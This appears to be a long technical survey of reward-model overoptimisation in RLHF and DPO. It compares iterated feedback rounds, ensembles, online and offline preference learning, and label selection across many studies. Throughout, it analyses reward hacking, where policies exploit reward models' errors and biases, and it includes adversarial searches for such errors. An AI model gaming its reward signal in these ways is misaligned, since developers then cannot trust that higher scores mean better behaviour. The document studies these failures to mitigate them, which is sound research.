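In the worked example, going 200 nats in one round gives a score of 0.74, while covering the same distance in four rounds of 12.5 nats each gives 3.68. The benefit comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, and any loss from ordinary noise remains. The prediction is optimistic because it relies on every round being as productive as the first. Gao and colleagues, who didn't run the experiment, expected the prediction to fail once the rounds became short enough.

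### How many comparisons are enough

They did vary the number of comparisons within a single round. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than guessing, whatever their size, and optimising against them barely improved the gold score. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation.

Collecting more comparisons improved the proxy more than repeating the same ones. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the proxy had a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. More feedback on the initial policy's outputs can therefore help considerably, even though it doesn't cover the text that RL will later produce.

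A much larger study suggests that the benefit then grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, begin with a simple theoretical model in which the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If developers choose $M$ pairs without knowing anything about quality, the comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses. Every other response is, as far as anyone can tell, average. The most a policy can do is pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt, and the best of $N$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The gain over the reference policy is therefore at most

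$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed and $p$ is the chance that a response suits a given prompt. With $p = 1$ and no shortage of divergence, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons, 4.2 for 4,000 and 5.2 for 300,000.

The assumption about how developers choose pairs is reasonable for offline collection, but it fails in iterated RLHF. Each new batch comes from a policy that training has pushed towards high scores, so the compared responses are no longer drawn blindly. The limit therefore doesn't apply to repeated rounds, and Aouad and colleagues leave collection that adapts to earlier results to future work.

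The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For each proxy, it measured the best gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. When labels were noiseless, a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this score. Plain $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for that exact formula.

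The fitted curve has no flat stretch below 2,000 comparisons, which suggests that the threshold Gao and colleagues found may be specific to their models. But the two studies added data differently. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the benefit of their larger datasets may therefore come from the wider range of prompts.

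### Noisy labels and ensembles

Real labellers are less consistent than the gold models in these experiments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%, and imitates this by flipping 25% of the gold model's labels at random. The policy was Pythia 1.4B, the proxy reward models ranged from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter gold model came from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and models for simulating human feedback.

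They trained five proxies on the same labels, varying only the random seed, and tried several ways of combining the scores. One was the average and another was the lowest of the five. A third took the average and subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}.$$

Suppose four of the five proxies give looping text a score of 5 and the fifth gives it −3, while all five give a polished answer 1. Averaging favours the looping text, whose mean score is 3.4. Both cautious methods favour the polished answer, because the looping text's lowest score is −3 and its penalised score, with $\lambda = 0.5$, is about −1.7.

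With best-of-n sampling, the cautious methods showed no overoptimisation even with noisy labels, whereas averaging did. Compared with a single proxy, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In PPO, the ensembles required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation completely. A single proxy required a weight of 0.2, which limited performance considerably. The ensembles also helped at every dataset size tested, so their benefit adds to that of extra comparisons.

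None of this required new feedback, so ensembles are an attractive alternative to another round of labelling. However, random flips are the easiest kind of labelling error to overcome. If the gold model favours a plain answer over a loop, the flipped labels still favour the plain answer 75% of the time, and with enough data a reward model can recover the right ranking. But if most labellers like the loop, the majority label is wrong. All five proxies would learn the same mistake from the same labels, and disagreement between them, which can otherwise reveal errors, would stay low.

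Aouad and colleagues also tested random noise, drawing each label from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. About a third of the labels changed, but the gold score grew with the number of comparisons in roughly the same way.

### Four rounds of feedback

Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi tested iterated RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Gao and colleagues had not tested it, and Coste and colleagues had collected all their labels in advance. The 2025 paper used Pythia 410M as the policy and the same 7-billion-parameter gold model as Coste and colleagues.

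In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model of 70 million parameters, always from the same starting checkpoint, and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran four rounds, using eight random seeds for almost every setting. The KL penalty barely restrained the policy, because its weight was 0.0001 and moving 200 nats from the reference policy therefore reduced the reward by only 0.02 points.

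After the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. The researchers tried several methods of using the comparisons from later rounds, each time restarting the policy from the reference model. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at high divergence with every method.

Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, and its advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank with each round, but improvement flattened after about three rounds in most settings, and a little overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every setting. These runs don't show the alignment collapse that Gauthier and colleagues describe, in which retraining makes a reward model's errors worse.

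They also fall short of the earlier prediction, in which every round is as productive as the first. One reason is that the best recipe restarted the policy each round, so the distances covered in different rounds don't add up as the prediction assumes. The setting closest to the prediction's assumptions, in which the policy continued from where it had stopped, performed worst.

### Separating volume from freshness

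Pooling all the comparisons gives the reward model more data as well as newer data, so either or both could explain its success. The other two ways of handling the data keep the dataset the same size, which helps isolate the effect of newer data.

| Reward model | Comparisons used | Whose outputs they cover |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,000 | The reference policy's |
| Fourth round, "take last" | 1,000 | The policy from the third round |
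| Fourth round, "sample" | 1,000 | About 250 pairs from each round |
| Fourth round, pooled | 4,000 | All four rounds |

"Take last" used the same number of comparisons as the first round but avoided the collapse at high divergence, so fresh comparisons helped even without a larger dataset. The pooled data did better than "sample", which drew on the same four policies in the same proportions, so volume also helped. "Sample" only slightly outperformed "take last", and making sure that each instruction appeared exactly once in the sample also made a modest difference.

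The evidence for freshness is weaker than the rest, because "take last" with a restarted policy was run with four seeds, while every other setting had eight. Freshness also required extra labels: the fourth-round reward model learned from 1,000 comparisons, but the gold model had already labelled another 3,000 to produce the policy that wrote the outputs being compared.

The experiment did not test spending the same budget on a single batch of 4,000 comparisons from the reference policy, so it does not show whether repeated rounds make better use of the labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute the success of pooling to the quantity of data. Pooling may also help because a restarted policy begins by writing like the reference model and then moves away from it. Pooled comparisons cover all stages of that change, while the newest ones mostly cover the end. McKinney and colleagues saw a similar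 problem in their simulated running robot when most of the labelled clips showed an agent that could already run well.

Some of the benefit of fresh outputs may be available without labelling them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that starts with a reward model trained on old comparisons and keeps adapting it to the current policy's responses during PPO. The policy improved faster on the true reward than it did with an ordinary fixed reward model. This adaptation can make old judgements apply better to new text, but it can't show whether people would dislike something they have never seen.

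### Restarting the policy

Restarting from the reference model was the most reliable choice in the experiment, even though it discards all the optimisation done in earlier rounds. Those rounds affect later ones only through the comparisons used to train the next reward model.

When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A restarted policy improved in every round with the same "sample" method for comparisons, so the way they handled the data doesn't explain the failure. They blame prolonged optimisation, which reduces variety and so leaves RL few alternatives to reinforce.

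They also tried a compromise that starts each round part of the way between the last starting point and the last trained policy:

$$\text{new start} = (1 - \eta) \times \text{old start} + \eta \times \text{trained policy}.$$

The formula averages the two models' parameters, with $\eta$ setting how much of the latest training to keep. On average, this policy improved steadily over the rounds, but it never matched the restarted one, and the worst overoptimised seeds didn't recover. It did noticeably better with a larger reward model of 160 million parameters. Wolf and colleagues conclude that developers who want to keep their progress between rounds need a good reward model and should stop each round early.

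Combining the reward models from successive rounds was less useful than combining the data. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or their parameters gave about the same results as using the newest one alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results from pooled comparisons by the fourth round. These reward models were trained on different batches, unlike those in Coste and colleagues' ensembles, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

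### Comparing the spread of scores

An average can hide a serious disagreement about a few outputs, and RL is drawn to the outputs with the highest scores. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with the distribution of gold scores. They first scaled each to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For proxy scores $r$ and gold scores $g$,

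$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(r, r')} + \overline{k(g, g')} - 2\,\overline{k(r, g)},$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of scores. The function $k$ is close to 1 for two similar scores and close to 0 for two very different ones. If the proxy and gold scores have the same distribution, scores from different models are as similar as scores from the same model, and the result is about zero. If the proxy gives a small group of answers extreme scores and the gold model doesn't, the result is higher.

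With pooled comparisons, the MMD fell early in training and then rose again at high divergence in every round, most quickly in the first. The proxy therefore still mis-scored the most heavily optimised outputs, even in later rounds where the average scores looked close.

A low MMD doesn't mean that the proxy is safe to optimise. MMD compares the overall distributions of gold and proxy scores without matching the scores output by output. Suppose the gold model scores three answers −1, 0 and 1, and the proxy scores the same answers 1, 0 and −1. The MMD is zero, even though the proxy ranks the answers in reverse order. "Take last" had a consistently low MMD in the fourth round but still produced a worse policy than pooling.

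### When the ranking inverts

Backwards rankings can occur in practice. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, trained a reward model based on Gemma2-2B-it, a small Google model. They compared its scores for responses sampled at high temperature with those of an 8-billion-parameter reward model that served as the oracle. Raising the temperature makes a language model choose unlikely words much more often. If one word is nine times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is only three times as likely at a temperature of 2.

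At a temperature of 1.5, the correlation between the reward model's scores and the oracle's was only 0.14. At 2.0 it was −0.50, so responses that the reward model scored higher tended to get lower scores from the oracle. Selecting responses with such a reward model would tend to reduce quality from the outset, whereas in the overoptimisation curves quality improves before it declines.

Jiang and colleagues found a failure on unfamiliar text. They call it severe reward hacking, but they didn't optimise a policy against the reward model in this test, so no policy was exploiting it. It's also uncertain how well the oracle judges such garbled writing, and the correlation can't show which of the two models was less accurate.

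High temperature also changes text differently from most RL, which tends to make a policy's outputs less varied. The result therefore shows how badly a reward model can extrapolate, but is less informative about what happens in a normal training run. Jiang and colleagues had also trained a second network to tell good responses from bad ones using the language model's internal representations. Its scores still had correlations of 0.59 and 0.52 with the oracle. It needed no comparisons on high-temperature text, so fresh feedback isn't the only possible remedy.

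### Whether the results carry over to larger models

A policy with 410 million parameters and a reward model with 70 million are tiny by current standards, but the general shape of overoptimisation seems to carry over to larger models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. The RL formula also works for methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores and found that the formula had half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

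The size of the policy may matter less than the size of the reward model. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Larger proxies were clearly harder to exploit. A developer with a large reward model would therefore probably see a less severe first-round collapse than Wolf and colleagues did, and later rounds may have less to correct.

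There is also reason to expect the opposite. Gao and colleagues say their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for models that can. They compared only two policy sizes, both far less capable than the models developers train today.

The study by Aouad and colleagues is much larger and supports the general finding that more comparisons allow more useful optimisation. But it uses a single batch of offline labels, and its best-of-n tests select among outputs from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so it can't show whether restarting is still the best choice or whether improvement still flattens after three rounds.

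Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a larger effect from collecting feedback during training. The Google DeepMind team updated both the reward model and a Gemma language model as each new choice arrived, and with fewer than 20,000 labels they matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. They also had the reward model estimate its own uncertainty, used a form of exploration meant to yield more information, and added a small positive nudge to each update, so the tenfold reduction in labels can't be credited to fresh feedback alone. Their prediction of a thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation.

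## Comparisons of offline and online preference learning

DPO and similar methods make it easier to isolate the effect of timing, because the same loss works on stored pairs of outputs and on pairs the policy has just generated. In most studies that compare the two, new pairs give better results. But a fixed model usually labels the new pairs, so these studies mainly test the effect of fresh samples and rarely that of fresh human judgement.

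### Three ways to run DPO

Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs. In each round of iterative DPO, the latest policy generates new responses, a person or model labels them, and training continues on the new pairs. Online DPO does this at every training step. The current policy generates two responses to each prompt, a labeller chooses between them, and the standard DPO loss is used to update the policy. The gradient treats the responses and choices as fixed, so it ignores how each update changes the pairs the policy will generate next.

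*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared online DPO with an offline version trained on stored human comparisons. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested possible reasons for the online advantage. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) found that the offline version did better.

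| Study | Labels on offline pairs | Labels on online pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | People | PaLM 2-L, a large Google language model |
| Tang and colleagues | A gold model with 11 billion parameters | A preference model with 770 million parameters, trained on the offline pairs |
| Zhang and colleagues | A reward model with 8 billion parameters | The same reward model |

The model that labelled the online pairs stayed fixed in all three studies. Unlike the other labellers, PaLM 2-L followed written instructions and was not fitted to an old set of comparisons, so its mistakes need not concentrate on outputs that such a set missed.

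### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on stored human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tried seven values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference policy. With weak KL constraints, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data. Their decline began during the first pass through the comparisons, so repetition can't explain it.

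They also tested two other losses. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, before multiplying by $\beta$. DPO's loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, however large it already is. Identity policy optimisation (IPO) instead aims for a fixed gap:

$$\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta = 1$, IPO's target is 0.5, which means the preferred response should become $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as likely relative to the other response as it was under the reference policy. Exceeding the target raises the loss. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than DPO, and the largest IPO model showed little or none. SLiC, a loss that stops widening the gap between the responses once it is large enough, did about as badly as DPO. With every loss, the smallest model started to deteriorate almost immediately.

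Length was part of the problem, particularly for the smallest model, but correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The usual training statistics did not predict overoptimisation either. A policy's accuracy at picking the preferred response in a pair had little or no relation to its win rate after controlling for model size. A quadratic curve in $d$ fits these results about as well as Gao and colleagues' RL formula, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

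Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to DPO's loss, which does not stop probability from moving to responses nobody compared. Song and colleagues also identified this weakness. Suppose one labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and the reference policy gives both the same probability. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever A and B are equally likely, whether at 50% each or 1% each. In the second case, the other 98% goes to other responses. Rafailov and colleagues checked this with a small network that chose sequences of actions. With all three losses, training on a single labelled pair moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and lowered the probability of the labelled ones.

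The preferred responses in the dataset can become less likely without the policy getting worse. In the summarisation runs, win rates at first improved as this happened, and only later declined. But offline DPO never samples from the policy, so its training doesn't show whether the probability has moved to better responses or to nonsense.

### Online DPO with an AI labeller

Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in the family, and had PaLM 2-L label the new pairs of responses it generated. Gemini Pro then compared the trained models' Reddit summaries with the starting model's. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply at around 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising and overtook it after 4,000.

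The online version also received far more feedback. At 128 pairs a step, it used about 512,000 labels by step 4,000. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons for their final reward model on the same task, so offline DPO probably trained on each stored pair several times. Some of its decline may be ordinary overfitting, which a larger offline dataset could have delayed.

Human raters then compared the best model from each method, which avoids penalising offline DPO for its late collapse.

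| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

The exact percentages for summaries match counts of 58, 26 and 7 out of 91, so the sample may have been small, but chance is unlikely to explain such wide margins. Online versions of IPO and SLiC also beat the offline versions on summaries, winning 65% and 71% of comparisons.

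The main difficulty is that the labeller changed along with the timing. People labelled the old pairs used for offline DPO, while a language model labelled the new pairs used for online DPO. On summarisation, with Gemini Pro as the judge, online DPO won 82% of comparisons with offline DPO when PaLM 2-L was the labeller, but only 47% with PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS. On helpfulness, where the policy was the larger PaLM 2-S, online DPO won 59% even with labels from PaLM 2-XS. Training offline DPO on old pairs labelled by PaLM 2-L would have separated the two effects, but the comparison did not include this condition.

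Another of their experiments comes closer to testing fresh judgement. They ran online DPO twice on freshly sampled pairs, once with PaLM 2-L as the labeller and once with a fixed reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's earlier labels. The policy trained with the reward model won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the one trained with PaLM 2-L, again according to Gemini Pro. Because the preferences in both runs ultimately came from PaLM 2-L, this is evidence that asking the labeller about new outputs helps. However, the reward model may have been a poor copy of PaLM 2-L even on old text, and the experiment doesn't separate that loss from the effect of staleness.

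Online feedback also makes the labeller's preferences very influential. Online DPO wrote noticeably longer responses than the other methods, though raters still scored them higher than other methods' responses of similar length. When Guo and colleagues told the labeller to favour "helpful and very short" responses, average response length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.26, barely above the starting model's 3.19. The researchers had asked for shorter text, but an unintended preference could shape the model just as readily.

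*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports better results than this method when an AI labeller gives scores instead of choices. Both methods collect feedback online, so the comparison concerns the form of the feedback.

### Why fresh samples help without new information

Tang and colleagues removed the difference in labellers between offline and online training by basing both on labels from one 11-billion-parameter gold model. This model relabelled four existing datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Offline IPO trained the policy directly on those labels. For online IPO, the researchers used the same labels to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled the policy's new responses. The policies were T5X models with 770 million parameters.

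Online IPO did better than the offline method at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, though only slightly higher for chat and harmlessness. This is surprising because the smaller preference model contained no preference information missing from the offline data. Its labels were also less accurate, matching the gold model's on about 70% to 90% of the training pairs. The offline method also had its training settings tuned by a search, while the online method used one fixed configuration.

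Both methods eventually overoptimised. The preference model was fixed, so, as expected, its accuracy on the online pairs fell as the policy moved away from the data. Fresh samples therefore improved the trade-off, but better labels were still needed.

Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap.

- Online data might cover more kinds of response. To check, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the order and trained offline on the result. This hardly helped, except on the chat data, where it came close to online performance. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, so order mattered as well as content.
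- The stored responses might be too poor to learn from. But offline training on pairs written by the final online policy, with gold labels, improved the starting model only slightly.
- The preference model might simply be better at ranking responses. It was, but among offline policies, better ranking did not go with better writing. The online policies ranked stored pairs no better than chance and still wrote better responses.
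- The loss might be at fault, since IPO compares two responses. The researchers replaced it with plain fine-tuning on whichever response won. The gap remained on most datasets, although shuffled online data now did about as well as online training.
- Larger policies might close the gap. At 3 and 11 billion parameters, the online advantage over ordinary offline data shrank slowly. The advantage over shuffled online data shrank much faster on two of the three tasks tested.

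These tests show that better stored responses are not enough by themselves, but they do not rule out coverage as an explanation for the gap. With a different loss or a larger policy, coverage explains much more of the gap than it does in the main experiment. All the policies are also small by current standards, and the importance of order may shrink further with scale.

Together with Rafailov and colleagues' explanation of DPO's failures, these results suggest a likely mechanism. When online training moves probability to unseen text, the policy soon produces that text, and even a fixed scorer can correct the problem if it gives the text a low score. Shuffling weakens this correction because a pair that exposes a problem may arrive long before or after the policy has that problem. If the scorer overrates the text, though, only a new judgement can correct the mistake.

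Small delays, introduced by shuffling the data slightly, did little harm to performance, which deteriorated only as the shuffling became more extensive. This suggests that frequent batches could capture most of the benefit of online sampling. Tang and colleagues, who ran these tests, also found that offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy.

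### A case where offline DPO did better

The offline version in Zhang and colleagues' experiment met that condition. Before training, EuroLLM-9B, a European language model, wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and an outside reward model scored them. The preferred response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected one was the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average. In the online run, the same reward model scored 16 new responses per prompt from the current policy.

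On seven sets of Danish test questions, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied much more. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases, writes more responses that exploit them, and gets high scores for those too. Offline DPO uses the same reward model, but only to label responses written before training.

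The explanation is plausible, but their experiment does not isolate it. Exploitation would raise the reward model's scores, but the comparison tracks only the test results. These stayed roughly level, which could equally mean that the online policy learned very little.

Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that online DPO can reduce to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. When they fine-tuned the same model on only the highest-scoring Danish responses, its score rose by just 0.1 points. If online DPO was doing much the same thing, it would have produced the flat result without amplifying any bias.

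The difference in the number of responses also matters. If scores are roughly normal, the chance of including at least one response two or more standard deviations below average is 77% with 64 responses and 31% with 16. If the online run built its pairs in the same way, they often had smaller score gaps. A fair test would use the same number of responses in both runs.

The 0.6-point difference is also not very reliable. Elsewhere in the paper, offline DPO on Danish data gained 1.0 points on the same tests. Training EuroLLM on another model's responses in several languages raised the Danish score by 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 for its own responses, even though its own responses usually worked better in other languages. Differences of half a point may therefore reflect the particular run or setup. Zhang and colleagues tested online DPO on one model and one language, and call the result "suggestive".

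The studies also measure success differently. The Danish tests cover reading, grammar and knowledge, which preference training may improve only slightly. Guo and colleagues asked people to judge open-ended responses, while Tang and colleagues used the gold model whose preferences the scorer had learned. Online DPO could therefore improve open-ended writing without changing scores on a knowledge test.

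If the feedback-loop explanation is right, it's a reason to avoid training a policy on live scores from a fixed reward model, but not to avoid collecting fresh human judgements, which could correct the reward model. Repeating the online run with a reward model retrained on new labels would test this directly. If the gain returned, the explanation would be much stronger.

### Starting with old comparisons and adding new ones

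Developers often have a large set of old comparisons and a limited budget for new ones. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) studies how to combine the two using posterior sampling. This method keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions instead of a single estimate. It repeatedly draws a function at random from this distribution, chooses the best action under that function, and updates the distribution with the resulting feedback.

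In Agnihotri's algorithm warmPref-PS, the old comparisons narrow the distribution before online learning starts. The algorithm also estimates each rater's competence, so that careless ratings count for less. Because it draws at random, it still tries options that the old data leave in real doubt. Agnihotri reports a significant reduction in regret, the reward lost while learning. He also finds that online learning matters most when the best policy is far from the reference policy. A second algorithm, PSPL, extends the approach to sequences of actions and comparisons between whole sequences.

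These results are proven, but warmPref-PS assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features. If a language model's reward model can't represent what people want, the distribution may concentrate on the wrong answer.

Another way to get more labelled pairs from the same labelling budget is to let the policy label some itself. *CoAct* (2026) starts with a set of labelled pairs. In each round, the current model writes several responses to new instructions. An outside labeller judges a selected few pairs, and the model supplies preferences for others. The outside labels can bring new information about what people want. The model's own labels add more training data but can repeat its existing mistakes.

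### Which outputs to label

When there are fewer labels than outputs, developers must choose which pairs to send to labellers. They commonly train several reward models and select the pairs on which the models' predictions disagree most. Christiano and colleagues used this method in their 2017 Atari and robotics work, but found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Newer work on control tasks has had similar trouble. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that its method with active selection matched or beat other algorithms on most of 12 tasks when a program supplied the labels, but did far worse on two. With crowd-sourced labels, no method did better with active selection than with random selection. None of the reward models predicted those labels well, so their disagreements may have been a poor guide to what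 they still needed to learn.

Methods for language models differ in which pairs they treat as most useful. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, because their outcome is hardest to predict, and proves a bound on the number of labels its method needs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) proposes two methods that select pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, since these give a clear signal for fine-tuning.

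The earlier example of looping text shows why it matters for reward hacking which pairs are labeled. The reward model scored the loop 5 and a polished answer 1, so it predicted that people would choose the loop 98% of the time. A rule that selects near-ties would skip this pair, although labeling it would reveal a serious mistake. A rule that selects large predicted differences would be more likely to include it. Selecting pairs on which reward models disagree would work only if some of the models scored this pair correctly.

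Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, deliberately search for such mistakes by training two language models against each other. The first writes a response, and the second sees it and writes an alternative to make an ensemble of preference models disagree. The first learns to write responses that are hard to exploit, so the second must keep looking for new weaknesses. Researchers can then send the resulting pairs to labellers.

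With a KL penalty of weight $\tau$, the second model's best strategy has the same form as the optimal policy in RLHF, with disagreement in place of reward:

$$\omega^*(y' \mid x,y) \propto \omega_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x,y)\,e^{\text{Var}(x,y,y')/\tau}.$$

Here $y$ is the first response, $y'$ is the alternative, and Var is the variance of the predicted preference probabilities. Suppose three models give $y$ a 90% chance of winning and two give it 10%. The variance is 0.154, so with $\tau = 0.05$ the alternative becomes about 22 times more likely relative to one on which all five agree. Training, which normally exploits a reward model's errors, therefore helps to find them.

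A pair counts as a genuine error if the ensemble's average prediction favours the wrong response and the true preference is clear. For example, people might prefer one response 80% of the time while the ensemble predicts 40%. In tests with a simulated labeller, the trained models produced more pairs with both high disagreement and a genuine error than the original models did.

### Label savings and reward hacking

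Melikidze and colleagues report matching or beating the results of fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Asghari and colleagues report a larger, tenfold reduction in labels for a full online system.

Written comments may also reduce the number of labels needed, since each one can explain what was wrong with a response. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research experiments. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, gives detailed feedback to a second copy of Haiku, which scores the plans during training. The experiment measures how much of the improvement is retained compared with training directly on Opus's scores, and how many Opus reviews the method needs. Because the reviewer is an AI model, the number of reviews is only a proxy for human effort.

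Using fewer labels does not necessarily reduce reward hacking. A policy trained on a sixth of the data can match another on a benchmark and still exploit the reward model when training continues. Measuring this would require tracking true quality as optimisation increases, as Tang and colleagues did for online and offline sampling. For active selection, the closest evidence here is Formenti and colleagues' count of errors found, which does not show that a policy trained after relabelling exploits fewer of them.

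Selecting pairs by disagreement can also miss reward hacking. As Formenti and colleagues acknowledge, an ensemble can agree on a wrong preference, and labellers then never see that pair, however often the policy produces it. Including some randomly chosen pairs from the current policy in every batch would give labellers a chance to catch such an error once it becomes common.

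## Reports from model developers and deployed systems

Developers of commercial models also have to decide which outputs people should judge and when, but they publish little about it. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model with all its human preference data and an account of how they collected it. The largest recent public datasets come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. Outsiders don't know how much of the preference data behind the latest models came from people rather than from other AI models.

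Some of the secrecy comes from contracts, because vendors' default terms often forbid customers to release the data they buy. Contracts also restrict when a developer can collect feedback. Vendors book labellers for subjects such as coding weeks ahead, so a team that would rather wait for a better policy may not be able to. If the model isn't improving, the team may have to keep paying for comparisons of outputs from models it has little confidence in. Lambert also expects teams to discard more of the early batches than the later ones, because early data tend to have more quality problems. Old comparisons in a commercial dataset can therefore be worse for reasons unrelated to changes in the policy.

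### What recent training recipes reveal

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how training methods have changed since 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a single pass through fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO. By 2024, some open models had a final stage of RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program rather than a labeller checks whether an answer is correct. Developers of closed models were using many stages of RLHF.

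For several 2026 models, developers first trained separate specialist models, called teachers, in areas such as maths and coding. A single student model then wrote its own responses, and training moved its probability for each next token towards the relevant teacher's. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each had ten or more teachers.

Lambert and Timbers describe the stages of training but don't report how many human comparisons were collected for any of the 2026 models, or when. The student model's samples are fresh, but the teacher models that correct them may have been trained on old human judgements or on none. Nemotron's developers ran the process twice and updated the teachers in between, which closely resembles iterated RLHF. It is unclear whether people made any new judgements between the two rounds.

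### Llama 2's weekly batches

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) is still one of the best sources of figures. Labellers wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and rated how much better the chosen one was. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, similar to Anthropic's weekly updates in 2022. As the data arrived, Meta trained better reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model. To counter distribution shift, it gathered comparisons on the latest models before each new round of tuning.

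Meta's batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The first seven supplied 20% of the total and the last three supplied 45%. Ziegler and colleagues had instead scheduled most of their labels for the first half of training. Meta's batches grew because it was hiring more labellers and they were getting faster, not because it chose the schedule for its effect on the reward model. The amount of feedback therefore rose along with the quality of the policy, so comparing successive versions can't separate their effects.

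Meta also changed the prompts over time, asking labellers to write simple ones at first and harder ones later. The average response in the comparisons grew from 159 tokens to 259, which could reflect padding or the harder prompts. As the models improved, labellers more often found the two responses nearly equal. The final helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of choices correctly when labellers called one response "significantly better", but only 54.7% when the difference was negligible or they were unsure. Later labels were therefore probably less informative, as in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project.

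To check for reward hacking, Meta also scored the policy with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. It saw no divergence between the two reward models' scores and suggested that the repeated updates might be helping. That is a reasonable guess, but Meta reported no comparison run without the updates, and the two reward models could have shared a bias.

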